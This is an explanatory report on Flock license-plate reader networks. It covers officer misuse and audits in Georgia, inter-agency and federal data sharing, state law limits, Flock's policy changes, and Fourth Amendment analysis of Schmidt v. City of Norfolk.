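Officers misused police databases long before Flock existed. About a decade ago, the Associated Press found hundreds of cases in which officers had looked up romantic partners, neighbors and others, according to Hey SoCal's *The troubling personal side of public surveillance*. An ordinary registration check gives an officer a name and address, and a plate-reader search can also show where the person went that morning.

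### The Georgia cases of 2026

In April 2026, Flock introduced Audit Assistance, an optional feature that flags suspicious activity such as repeated searches for the same car. Over the next few months, Georgia departments uncovered misuse they had missed.

Audits by the Cherokee County sheriff's office found anomalies in three employees' license-plate searches. Investigators arrested a deputy on June 12 and later a lieutenant and a sergeant, who each face a felony charge of violating their oath of office and a misdemeanor over plate data, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Internal audit exposes Cherokee deputies misusing license plate readers*. On June 25, after an internal audit, police in Albany asked the Georgia Bureau of Investigation to examine five officers. The department fired all five, and the bureau's agents arrested them. One faces 11 counts of misusing plate data (Georgia Bureau of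 Investigation, 2026).

More cases followed across the state. Savannah fired six police employees, while DeKalb County suspended eight without firing or charging any of them, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Tool for tracking Flock camera access leads to more police abuse allegations* (2026). Gwinnett County police gained access to the expanded auditing system in June. In September they fired three officers, and authorities charged two of them that month, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse*.

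The safeguards, which Savannah's mayor said had worked, caught the officers only after the searches, and sometimes long after. Georgia agents accuse one former drug-task-force officer of improper searches going back to 2024.

Georgia has more known cases than any other state, but its officers may be no worse than those elsewhere. The Daily Signal's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* quotes Christopher Ingraham, who works on the Institute for Justice's database, as saying he believed Flock had offered the auditing tool in Georgia first. If so, other states' logs probably contain similar cases that nobody has found yet.

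Flock says it will require all its law-enforcement customers to use the tool by the end of 2026 and will lock out users whose searches look abnormal until an administrator reviews them. Departments still have to investigate the warnings themselves. In Milwaukee, an internal-affairs detective investigated another officer's misuse of Flock. Prosecutors later charged the detective, alleging that he then used Flock to track someone himself.

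### Weak accounts and cameras

The audits also depend on knowing who ran each search. In Indianapolis, an officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Those searches would have been logged under the colleague's name, so a suspicious supervisor might have questioned the wrong officer first.

Departments also forget to close accounts. A former employee of the Effingham County sheriff's office in Georgia still had access to Flock and searched it more than 60 times between June 15 and July 5, 2026, according to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation (2026). In Akron, Ohio, an officer kept searching while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again while suspended.

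At the start of August 2026, Flock began requiring multi-factor authentication, so all users need a second proof of identity as well as a password. This makes a stolen password much less useful and a shared login less convenient. It may not stop former employees who still have the device that supplies the second proof, so departments also need to close accounts on the day people leave.

The cameras are vulnerable to anyone who can reach them, as the researcher's 30-second break-in and the September 2026 theft of one camera's files showed. A stolen login is a greater danger than a stolen camera because it could open the searchable records of many cities, while the camera can expose the images stored in it. Langley writes that Flock has hired the security firm Bishop Fox to review its products and has created a program for outside researchers to report flaws. Leonardo, which makes the competing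 ELSAG reader, told the Post that it offers training and auditing tools to encourage responsible use.

### Where the cameras are and who gets stopped

The risk of a wrongful stop varies across a city because some neighborhoods have more cameras than others. In Norfolk, cameras are concentrated in majority-Black neighborhoods, according to a 2026 statistical analysis by Steven Keener, John Finn and Andrew Baird that the Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law cite in their brief. The two groups compare the pattern with redlining, the old practice of marking Black neighborhoods as bad places to lend money.

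A map of cameras doesn't show why police chose those locations. A department may have put cameras where residents report the most crime, and those residents may want them there. Whatever the reason, a driver who passes seven cameras a day has seven times as many chances of a false match as a driver who passes one, and leaves a much fuller record for an officer to misuse.

There is less evidence about who gets stopped. The family in Aurora was Black, but individual cases can't show whether police wrongly stop Black drivers more often than others. No comprehensive database of plate-reader errors exists. To answer the question, departments would have to record the driver's race and the outcome of every stop that follows an alert, including mistaken stops.

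## Who can search a city's data

A city that subscribes to Flock owns its plate reads under the contract, but Flock stores them on its servers, and officers from thousands of other agencies may be able to search them. The software's sharing settings determine who can search, and a police administrator can usually change those settings without going back to the city council.

Ownership lets the city switch off sharing at any time and decide how long Flock keeps the reads. But the city can't take back what another department has already found, because each agency decides how long to keep the results of its searches, according to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a University of Washington Center for Human Rights study of police records from across Washington state.

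Departments can also search far more data than they own. In 2025, a sharing report for the police in Renton, near Seattle, listed 91 organizations that had given the department access to their networks. A network is one customer's cameras and their plate reads. The department's log recorded searches of up to 6,511 networks.

Who holds the data matters because the holder can give it to others. Stanley (2025), writing for the ACLU, found that Flock's default agreement with police departments gives the company a license to share their plate data. Flock says it never does so without the customer's permission. Both statements may be true, since a company can have a contractual right and not use it. But a city that relies on Flock's promise would be safer if the contract included it.

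### From one neighbor to the whole country

According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a police department can share its license-plate reads with nobody, with departments it picks individually, with every agency within a set distance, such as ten miles, or with every agency in its state. Sharing with a chosen department doesn't have to be mutual, and Flock keeps separate lists of the networks a department has shared with others and the networks others have shared with it.

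National Lookup covers the most cameras, but members can search one another's cameras only for a complete plate number. An officer in Ohio can look up where a known car has been, but not every gray SUV that passed a clinic in Oregon. A search like that requires direct sharing, which some departments allow widely. The police in Arlington, Washington, had opened their network to hundreds of agencies around the country.

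Police agencies can search Flock's nationwide network only if they share their own data. That is probably why about 75% of Flock's police customers had joined the network by August 2025, according to Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who has investigated the company. A town that joined that spring could search more than 80,000 cameras in return for sharing its own ten. Agencies join by ticking a single checkbox. Joining reduces the privacy of the town's drivers, whose movements thousands of agencies can now look up.

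Private customers that give police access to their cameras can't search police cameras in return. Police in Yakima, Washington, had access to the cameras of 92 Lowe's hardware stores, some in other states.

Residents can't always find out who has access. In August 2026, the ACLU of Rhode Island checked the transparency portals of 18 municipalities, which are public web pages where departments describe how they use their cameras. Eight didn't list the agencies that could search their data.

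### The Texas search for a woman who had an abortion

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, ran two Flock searches for a woman's car, according to logs obtained by EFF. The reason entered in the log was "had an abortion, search for female". The first search covered one week of reads from 17,684 cameras, and the second covered a month of reads from 83,345, about two thirds of the plate cameras Flock had in service by the end of that year. The searches included cameras in Illinois and Washington, where abortion is legal, and the car turned up in Dallas.

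404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman* made the search public later that month. Sheriff Adam King said that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock repeated his account, called the coverage misleading, and said she was a missing person who had never been under criminal investigation.

Records that EFF later obtained contradict much of this. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". The woman had taken the pills more than two weeks before anyone called the deputies, so there was no sudden medical emergency. Her partner made the call, and the lead detective's sworn affidavit doesn't mention worried relatives or blood. Deputies collected the partner's photographs, the envelope the medication came in and the instructions for taking it. They also asked the district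 attorney's office whether they could charge her, and prosecutors told them that Texas law did not allow it.

A week after the search, the woman went to the sheriff's office. Detectives thought she had come to give her side of the story, so they interviewed her and read her text messages about the abortion. They learned only afterward that she wanted to report her partner. She said he had choked her and put a gun to her head less than an hour after the abortion. Prosecutors later charged him over the assault.

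The sergeant wrote a separate report on June 5, after the search had become national news. It describes a large amount of blood at the home and a fear that the partner had hurt the woman and her children. It doesn't mention the abortion or explain the reason logged for the search. According to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock to Search*, the sheriff's office also used Axon's Draft One, an AI program that drafts police reports, to help write about the incident and its legal implications.

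The sergeant may well have been worried about the woman, with good reason if her account of her partner is true. But if deputies were also asking whether they could charge her, her safety wasn't their only concern. The records don't show which concern led to the search, and the officers may not have separated the two.

Police departments in Illinois and Washington had already agreed to share their data, so nobody there had to approve the search when a Texas officer typed the word "abortion". A search of Texas cameras alone would probably have found the car, because the reads that located it came from Dallas.

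The case led two House Democrats, Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025), to open an inquiry into Flock. They noted that officers must enter a reason for a search but said it was unclear whether officers ever needed a warrant.

### Federal accounts and the 2025 pilots

A federal agency can search local cameras most directly through its own Flock account. In August 2025, a Denver television station revealed that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency of the Border Patrol, had one. Flock had told its customers that the Department of Homeland Security had no access.

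Flock chief executive Garrett Langley (2025), in *Ensuring Local Compliance*, acknowledged limited pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the department's criminal-investigation arm. He said the pilots were meant to fight human trafficking and fentanyl distribution, admitted that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate, and said Flock had paused all federal pilots. Flock later confirmed to Wyden that the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, which Langley had not mentioned, had also had access.

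Logs from Washington state show that Border Patrol agents ran thousands of searches there between May and August 2025, giving reasons such as "immigration", "investigation" and "targeting". They searched the data of at least 17 local agencies. Some had knowingly shared their data with the Border Patrol, but at least ten police departments had not explicitly done so. The table shows five departments whose records the University of Washington researchers examined.

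| Department | Shared directly with agencies outside Washington | Shared directly with Border Patrol | Border Patrol searches in log | Other immigration-related searches in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auburn | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centralia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Renton | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lynnwood | No | No | No | Yes |
| Olympia | No | No | No | No |

Renton is the most worrying case because its sharing report listed no agency outside the state, so an administrator who checked it would have thought the data was safe. The researchers couldn't tell whether Flock had given the Border Patrol "back door" access or whether departments had joined National Lookup without realizing that it included federal agents.

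Flock Safety replied in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* that it never enrolls agencies in automatic sharing. National Lookup is the more likely explanation, because Wyden wrote that CBP could use it and Langley promised that federal users would no longer be added to it. If so, departments agreed to share but did not know with whom. Kaste (2025) reported for NPR that Phil Neff, the center's research coordinator, was shocked by how often the searches seemed to come from federal agents.

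### Local officers who search for federal agents

Federal agents can search a city's data without their own account if a local officer runs the search for them. In 2025, 404 Media documented more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police had made on behalf of federal law enforcement, according to The Journalist's Resource.

In the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026), a Florida state trooper described how police search plate data for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). An ICE agent calls about a driver the agency wants to arrest. If the agent can show a warrant for the driver's arrest or deportation, the trooper looks up the car and reports where it tends to be and at what times. ICE has cooperation agreements with police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, and such help is legal in Florida and Texas.

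Washington law limits local help with civil immigration enforcement, so searching plate data for immigration agents can break state law. In May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches with "ICE" as the reason, each across 89 networks. The University of Washington researchers considered that almost certainly a violation. Other searches are harder to judge. Police in Kent gave "HSI assist" as a reason, and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) handles child exploitation and drug trafficking as well as immigration cases. By 2025, however, the government had reportedly moved about 90% of HSI's investigators to deportation work.

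Police can also help ICE without running a search. Many departments check passing cars against hot lists from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which sorts wanted plates into topics such as stolen vehicles and missing persons. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that one of the lists in use across the country targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. A filter on search reasons would not stop these alerts, because nobody has to type a reason to receive them, so a department would have to turn off that hot list.

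### Borrowed logins, subpoenas and commercial databases

A federal agent could also use a local officer's login. The log would then show the officer's name, as in the Indianapolis case of a borrowed account. Multi-factor authentication doesn't prevent this, because a willing officer can pass on the code. Little public evidence shows how often federal agents do this. Fuck Flock's *Documented Misuse*, an anonymous activist timeline, describes a possible case involving a federal firearms agent in Loveland, Colorado, but it is weak evidence on its own.

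A subpoena, a legal demand for records, can force the release of a city's data even when the city wants to refuse. Immigration agencies can issue some subpoenas without a judge, but they need a court to enforce them. They could send one to the city, which owns the plate reads, or to Flock, which stores them. Turning off network sharing doesn't block a subpoena, but Flock can't hand over reads it has already deleted.

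ICE can bypass cities by buying data. Stanley (2025) recalls in *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* that the ACLU of Northern California described the agency's use of a Motorola system as early as 2019. More recently, ICE ordered mobile readers from Motorola and renewed its access to a Thomson Reuters database of more than 20 billion plate scans, according to Reader Supported News' *The Powerful Tools in ICE’s Arsenal to Track Suspects — and Protesters*. Thomson Reuters has said the data can show when someone regularly parks at an address other than their own.

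Motorola's database draws on police cars, fixed cameras, toll plazas, parking systems and private contributors, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's license plate app quietly expands a nationwide surveillance web*. According to Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (2026), ICE was moving to extend its nationwide plate-data contract in November 2026, while its officers were reportedly scanning cars at random despite the department's privacy rules.

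A city that drops Flock over immigration searches may gain less than it expects. That month, a Flock spokesperson said the company was the only major plate-reader vendor without a Homeland Security contract (Wilkins, 2026, *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*). This comparison can make Flock look better than it is, because a rival's contract might cover body cameras or radios and give the government no access to a city's reads. Still, a council choosing a new vendor should ask whether it has such a contract and what the contract covers.

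### State limits and how they failed

More than a dozen states have laws on plate readers, but there is no consistent national framework, according to Route Fifty's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026). States have limited sharing mainly by restricting who can receive the data, as California does, or the purposes for which recipients can use it, as Illinois does.

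California's SB 34, passed in 2015, bars police from sharing plate data across state lines. Flock left National Lookup available to California departments until March 2025 and did not block new sharing with agencies in other states until that June, according to its notice to California customers (Flock Safety, 2026). In October 2025, the state's attorney general sued El Cajon, accusing it of sharing plate data with police in other states.

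In Mountain View, city officials said Flock had turned on a nationwide search setting without the police department's permission. Federal users who gained access included firearms agents, Air Force bases and the General Services Administration's inspector general, according to Ban the Cams' *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data* (2026), a summary on an activist site. A statewide setting that the city hadn't chosen also opened 29 of its 30 cameras to California agencies it hadn't approved. Sharing with those agencies would not breach SB 34's ban on sharing across state lines.

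In March 2026, Flock admitted that out-of-state police had been able to search some California networks in 2025, including Ventura County's. The company took full responsibility but said it sometimes couldn't determine the cause because its software hadn't kept enough records of settings changes. Flock Safety's *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California to Ensure Lawful and Responsible Use* (2026) adds that the company has never shared data without explicit permission. But Flock can't be sure of that for networks where it doesn't know who turned sharing on.

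A 2023 Illinois law prohibits sharing plate data to enforce immigration or abortion laws, and out-of-state police must first promise in writing not to use it that way. Flock added a screen where they could do so. Some agencies made the promise but then entered prohibited reasons for their searches, so in June 2025 Flock began blocking searches that contained certain words from reaching Illinois cameras.

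After the Texas abortion search, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias reviewed data sharing at 12 local police agencies. The review found that CBP had access to Illinois data through its pilot, which Flock's leadership had not known about, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. If so, Flock's earlier denials may have been careless rather than dishonest, but they would still have misled any city that relied on them.

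The sharing may not have been the clear violation Giannoulias called it. Illinois Times reported that CBP may have used the data to investigate human trafficking, and the law limits sharing for immigration enforcement, not every use by an immigration agency. Settling the question would require knowing why agents ran each search, and a reason such as "investigation" is too vague to show that.

California's approach is easier to enforce because software can block an agency in Texas regardless of why its officers want the data. But it also blocks a Nevada detective looking for a murderer. Neither approach stops an officer inside the state from running a search as a favor to a federal agent.

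Virginia limits plate readers to a short list of criminal matters, and Langley reads the law as barring federal agencies from the data entirely. The University of Washington researchers wrote in 2025 that police appeared to regularly violate the California, Illinois and Virginia laws. Washington State had no plate-reader law at the time but passed one in 2026. Stanwood, a small city that had switched off its 14 cameras, then planned to turn them back on, according to Stop Flock's news digest, *Articles & Evidence*. Rules on plate readers can therefore increase the number of cameras in use as well as reduce searches.

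### The case for wide sharing

The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, many of them tiny, and a suspect can drive through a dozen jurisdictions in an afternoon. Langley (2026), in *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards*, argues that federal agencies exist partly to connect these police agencies. His examples include the hunt for the gunman who attacked Brown University in Rhode Island, whose car police traced to New Hampshire. Flock also cites a case in Taylor, Michigan, where local police and Homeland Security Investigations used its cameras to break up a child sex-trafficking ring and arrested seven people.

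These are good reasons to share, and a detective who had to call every department along a highway would lose hours that matter. But police hunting a gunman need quick access for one investigation, while National Lookup gives every member standing access for all of them. Few departments would refuse to help in the cases Langley cites, so those cases don't show whether a city should let a stranger in another state run a search for any reason.

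Olympia shared its data only with agencies inside Washington, and its log contained no immigration-related searches. The limit meant its officers gave up easy access to cameras in Portland, two hours away. But Lynnwood also shared only within the state, and its log still contained immigration-related searches.

### What Flock has changed

Flock put federal agencies in a separate category in August 2025 and removed them from statewide and national searches. In March 2026 it resumed federal work under new rules. Local departments are hidden from federal agencies by default and must choose to become visible. A federal agency must then request access, and the department must accept. Under these rules, an administrator could no longer give the Border Patrol access by turning on a setting meant for something else.

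The public still can't see a full list of Flock's federal customers. Langley wrote that Flock had no contracts with ICE or other Homeland Security agencies, but also that some of its law-enforcement contracts were too sensitive to discuss.

Flock has done less about local officers who run searches on someone else's behalf. It automatically blocks immigration and reproductive-care searches in California and lets administrators elsewhere turn on the same filter. It also makes officers choose an offense from a standard list. In August 2026 it announced that cities could limit sharing by offense. Langley explained that a city could share its cameras for stolen cars and violent crime but not for immigration enforcement. By the end of 2026, police searches will need a case code, except for emergency searches, which the system will flag for review.

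These controls work best when officers are honest about what they are doing. Marlow told The Atlantic, in remarks quoted by Wilkins, that officers had given reasons such as "hehehe" and "LOL". A standard list of reasons prevents such entries, but an officer who wants to help ICE can still choose a different offense. The possibility of false reasons also undermines an assurance that Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, gave Wyden in October 2025. Haley said credible allegations of abuse were statistically negligible, as Hansen-White (2025) reported.

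According to the activist H.C. van Pelt, in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, a Flock vice president suggested that police temporarily turn off national sharing after records requests exposed what officers were searching for. The company was working on ways to redact the search logs.

Requiring officers to enter a case code should make it riskier to give a false reason for a search, because a supervisor can compare the code with the case file. But the file belongs to the department that ran the search, and the city whose cameras recorded the car sees only the code.

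## When recording cars on public roads counts as a search

Most of the limits on searching plate reads come from Flock's software and state laws, which the company or a legislature can change. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution would restrict every police department's use of plate readers, whatever its contract or state law allowed, but only if recording cars or looking up the records later counts as a search.

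The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Courts define "search" more narrowly than most people do. An officer who glances at a parked car's plate, for example, has not conducted a search and needs no reason or permission to look. For a search, police usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Until June 2026, almost every court that considered plate readers decided that police were not conducting a search and so needed no warrant.

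### Why a driver has little privacy on a public road

Courts once asked mainly whether police had physically intruded on someone's property. The Supreme Court added a second test in Katz v. United States (1967), after FBI agents attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth. The Court held that the agents had conducted a search even though they never entered the booth. Judges still use the test from Justice John Harlan's concurring opinion, which requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society accept that expectation as reasonable.

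The second requirement decides most cases. If police watch people openly for long enough, people may stop expecting privacy, which would make the watching lawful under this requirement. The Supreme Court limits this danger by also asking how much privacy from the government people had when the amendment took effect in 1791.

Travelers on a public road had little expectation of privacy in their movements. In United States v. Knotts (1983), police hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a container of chemicals and followed the car carrying it to a cabin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because a driver shows anyone watching which roads the car takes, where it stops and where it turns off. This is the public-exposure rule. The Court used similar reasoning about a car's exterior in New York v. Class (1986). Courts see nothing private in a plate number, because state law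 requires drivers to display their plates.

Under these rulings, police do not conduct a search when they photograph one plate with one camera, and even the two drivers suing Norfolk accept that. But the beeper in Knotts helped officers follow one suspect on one trip, and they had to stay close enough to pick up its signal. The Court left open whether other principles would apply to "dragnet type law enforcement practices".

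### Trackers, phone records and planes

In United States v. Jones (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its position for four weeks, to within 50 to 100 feet. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but they disagreed about why. The majority relied on the fact that police had physically attached the tracker to the suspect's property. That reasoning doesn't help a driver who objects to a roadside camera, which records the car without touching it.

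Five justices, in two opinions, thought the long-term tracking itself invaded the driver's privacy. Samuel Alito wrote for four of them that people had always assumed police would not, and mostly could not, record a car's every movement for a very long time. Sonia Sotomayor listed trips that a tracker would expose, including visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, a defense lawyer and a mosque.

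The Court adopted that view in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Investigators had obtained a robbery suspect's phone records without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 locations, most from a 127-day period, or about 101 a day. The Court held, five to four, that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements" and that obtaining the records was a search. Under the third-party doctrine, people normally lose protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Court declined to apply that doctrine to the phone companies' records, partly because people who carry phones don't in any real sense choose to report their location.

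Lawyers for drivers now apply the Court's reasoning about phone location records to plate readers. Those records revealed intimate details through a person's routine, and getting them cost police far less than following someone. They also let police trace anyone's past movements, including those of people nobody had suspected at the time. Each record placed the phone only within a wedge of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles, so police had to infer where the suspect had gone. The Court held that obtaining the records was a search despite this need for inference.

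Other parts of the opinion favor the police. The justices called their decision narrow and said they were not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. They also pointed out that, unlike a car, a phone goes indoors with its owner.

Three years later, the Fourth Circuit applied Carpenter to aerial surveillance of a whole city in Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department (2021). The Fourth Circuit is a federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal trial judges in Virginia, Maryland and three other states. A contractor's planes had photographed about 90% of Baltimore for up to 12 hours a day and kept the images for 45 days. People and cars appeared as blurred dots, but police could use other records to identify the people.

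A narrow majority held that looking at this data was a search. It distinguished brief tracking, which police could always do, from prolonged tracking that reveals "intimate details through habits and patterns". The majority thought it mattered little that the planes recorded nothing at night, because most people start and end the day at home. In dissent, Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson objected that an analyst needed hours to reconstruct a couple of hours of one person's movements.

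### Aggregation theory and the objections to it

Aggregation theory, also called the mosaic theory, reconciles these later rulings with Knotts. Under this theory, anyone may observe a single trip on a public road, but recording a person's trips for long enough can be a search. The argument against plate readers has four premises, and critics have disputed each of them.

The argument that recording cars on public roads can count as a search begins with the premise that people reasonably expect nobody to record all their public movements for weeks, even though anyone may see each one. A stranger who sees someone at a pharmacy, at work, at a bar and outside a sister's house learns much more than one who sees that person only at the pharmacy. Before cheap electronics, police needed a team of officers to learn that much, so they rarely tried. The objection that a hundred public facts are still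 public has some force, because it is odd for a right to depend on what surveillance used to cost. However, lower courts can't reject the premise, since the Supreme Court accepted it in Carpenter.

The theory also assumes that a long record reveals things that separate observations do not. In the appeals-court decision that led to Jones, judges wrote that someone who knows all of another person's travels can deduce whether that person is a weekly churchgoer, a heavy drinker or an unfaithful husband. Critics reply that detectives have always pieced facts together. In a lecture on Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, Fourth Amendment scholar Orin Kerr recalls that connecting information used to count as good police work. A single observation can also reveal more than a thousand others if it puts a car outside an abortion clinic. This suggests that protecting only long records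 would leave some of the most sensitive plate reads unprotected.

A driver must also show that the cameras themselves give police the revealing picture. Under Carpenter, police can't escape the Fourth Amendment just because they had to draw inferences. But nearly every police tool supports some inference, and police can infer where someone is even from a car parked outside a bar. The majority in Beautiful Struggle asked which tool had made the deductions possible. That can be hard to answer when a detective needed two sources, such as plate reads that put a car near a hospital and a nurse who then said which patient the driver visited.

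Finally, the theory requires judges to be able to tell when a collection has grown too big, and Kerr thinks it fails there. If the law depended on how many cameras a town had, police would buy just fewer than the limit. Nobody could say which combinations counted if it depended instead on combining data from different cameras. Kerr concludes that courts can coherently treat plate-reader use either as always a search or, on public roads, as never one.

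That conclusion seems too strong. The Court held in Carpenter that obtaining seven days of phone location records was a search, and it did not decide whether obtaining fewer days would be. A similar limit on the days a query covers would be arbitrary, but officers could follow it because they choose the dates, whereas they can't know before a query how many reads it will return.

### Schmidt v. City of Norfolk

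Two drivers sued to stop Norfolk's police from recording their cars without a warrant. Lee Schmidt is a Navy veteran who lives in Norfolk, and Crystal Arrington is a healthcare worker from neighboring Portsmouth who often visits family and drives clients in the city. In February 2025, Judge Mark Davis let the case go ahead because their account of the cameras was plausible. After both sides had gathered evidence, he ruled for the city without a trial on January 27, 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Opinion and Order*, 2026).

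Norfolk has 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters, since each camera faces one direction and a busy intersection may need four. Over about four and a half months in 2025, they recorded Schmidt's vehicles about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. The Institute for Justice also uses higher totals, 526 for Schmidt and 849 for Arrington, which include records from other organizations' cameras in the region.

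The city argued that its camera network was too sparse to follow anyone. The City of Norfolk's *Defendants' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) puts the cameras' coverage at 0.1138% of the city's roads, or about two miles out of 1,700. More than half of the plates they recorded appeared only once in four months. Schmidt and Arrington were among the 5% of vehicles that appeared most often, but pairs of photographs taken within half an hour of each other covered only about 1% of each driver's time between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m.

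The road figure is a poor guide to what the cameras reveal, because cameras that cover little of the road can still record many drivers. Norfolk's police put theirs at busy intersections and entrances to the city, and tried to leave criminals no easy way around them. The share of plates that appeared only once is also less reassuring than it seems, because it includes people passing through, and every misread can create a plate that never appears again.

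*Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) describes the work of two experts the drivers relied on. One of them, the mathematician Chad Higdon-Topaz, simulated more than 15,000 typical trips within Norfolk. About 79% of the trips passed at least one camera, and 55% passed at least two, which would have let police infer part of the route. For a hypothetical driver with six regular trips, Higdon-Topaz calculated a 99.4% chance that police could reconstruct at least one of them and a 77.9% chance that they could reconstruct at least three.

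Those last figures are less impressive than they look. If each trip independently has a 55% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in six trips is 1 − 0.45⁶, or more than 99%. Success means only that software can suggest the fastest route between two cameras, which the driver may not have taken. The city also pointed out that in more than half of the simulated trips, police could not have reconstructed even a quarter of the route. However, the simulation does show large differences within Norfolk, and in some neighborhoods nearly every trip passed two cameras.

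Andrew Wheeler, the crime analyst who helped evaluate Buffalo's plate-reader roadblocks, analyzed the drivers' actual reads. On one day the cameras recorded Arrington 14 times. One read showed her heading into her father's neighborhood, and another showed her leaving about an hour later. Wheeler inferred that she had visited him and for roughly how long. He also found a pattern in Schmidt's trips to a supermarket.

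The city objected that the drivers' lawyers had told Wheeler beforehand which places mattered. That seriously weakens Wheeler's method as a test of whether police could discover an unknown friend or church from the plate reads alone. But detectives who look up a suspect's car often know where the suspect's relatives live, so the method is closer to real police work than the city suggested.

### Why the judge ruled for the city

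Davis found that the cameras did not record the whole, or nearly the whole, of a person's movements. On days when the cameras read one of the drivers' plates more than once, the reads were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. He compared the network to Baltimore's aerial photographs covered by a black sheet of paper with 75 holes in it. Police could fill the gaps with other evidence, such as doorbell video or interviews, but he reasoned that the more of this work they had to do, the less the cameras themselves were tracking anyone.

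Davis also considered a simpler reason to rule for the city. Norfolk's police had never looked up either driver's plate, and photographs that nobody examines reveal no one's movements. (Because police had not looked up their plates, the drivers had standing, the right to sue, only over the recording and not over queries.) Davis did not rest the decision on this reason, and instead ruled for the city after considering what the database could reveal if officers did query it.

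Davis agreed with other judges that plate readers could become too intrusive. He could not say when, but for Norfolk his answer was "not today". In a footnote, he said a city with cameras at one street corner after another might get a different result. After the ruling, a city spokesperson called the cameras "fully compliant with the Constitution", according to Courthouse News' *Judge holds Norfolk’s license plate reader use constitutional*. That claim goes further than the decision, which covers the network as the evidence described it in 2025.

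Soyfer and Frommer argue on appeal that Davis set the bar too high. The majority in Beautiful Struggle asked whether prolonged tracking could reveal habits, and it found a search even though the planes recorded nothing at night or indoors. Their reading of that case seems better, because a record with such gaps hardly captured the whole of anyone's movements either. But Davis can fairly answer that the planes followed every car and pedestrian for as long as the planes were in the air, while Norfolk's cameras lose a car as soon as it has passed.

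The lawyers also fault him for paying little attention to cost, which mattered in Carpenter. Norfolk pays $437,500 a year for 175 working cameras. Posting an entry-level officer at each one around the clock would take 525 officers and cost more than $32 million. The cameras are far cheaper, but no police department would ever have posted officers at all those locations, and the low price doesn't show how much the cameras reveal.

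Davis found some support in a 2025 Virginia law that cut the retention period from 30 days to 21 and restricted searches. He took it as a sign that the public accepts plate readers within those limits, though it could equally mean that people were uneasy about them. But he stressed that judges can't simply defer to a legislature on what the Constitution allows.

### Comparing reads with phone locations

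Davis's most concrete point was about the number of reads. Schmidt had 475 over 134 days, about 3.5 a day, and Arrington had 325 over 135 days, about 2.4 a day. Davis used averages of two to three, partly because the city's expert left out repeat photographs by the same camera within a minute. By comparison, the phone in Carpenter produced about 101 locations a day. Google's Location History, the source of the records in the Supreme Court's 2026 Chatrie case, logged a phone's location about every two minutes, or 720 times a day.

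| Records | Locations per day | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Arrington, Norfolk's cameras | 2.4 | 10 hours |
| Schmidt, Norfolk's cameras | 3.5 | 6.8 hours |
| Schmidt, all cameras in the region | 3.9 | 6.1 hours |
| Arrington, all cameras in the region | 6.3 | 3.8 hours |
| The phone in Carpenter | 101 | 14 minutes |
| Google's Location History | 720 | 2 minutes |

Measured this way, the phone records in Carpenter were roughly 30 times as dense as Schmidt's plate reads and 40 times as dense as Arrington's. Google's records were about 200 times as dense as Schmidt's plate reads and 300 times as dense as Arrington's.

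A court that counts only one city's cameras will underestimate what an officer in that city can find. Arrington lives outside Norfolk, and the city's own cameras made only 38% of her reads. Police departments in Virginia can share plate data with one another, so a Norfolk officer who looked her up might see many of the rest. Counting all the cameras, her car was read 6.3 times a day, and the phone in Carpenter was located only 16 times as often.

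Daily averages also don't show how much a person's driving varies from day to day. Norfolk's cameras did not record Arrington at all on nearly two thirds of days. The city's expert put her average at 2.1 reads a day, so she averaged about six on the days she did appear. The average time between reads can mislead in the same way. Suppose cameras record a commuter twice in the morning and twice in the evening, with 15 minutes between the reads in each pair and eight and a half hours between the pairs. The average gap is three hours, even though police know a good part of both journeys.

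Soyfer and Frommer go further, arguing that the cameras record a moving car about as often as phone companies recorded the suspect in Carpenter. People drive for only about an hour a day, while 101 phone locations a day come to 4.2 an hour. The arithmetic is right, but it compares the one hour a car is being driven with an average over the phone's whole day. The phone produced another 97 or so locations in the other 23 hours, and these could show roughly where its owner worked, prayed and slept.

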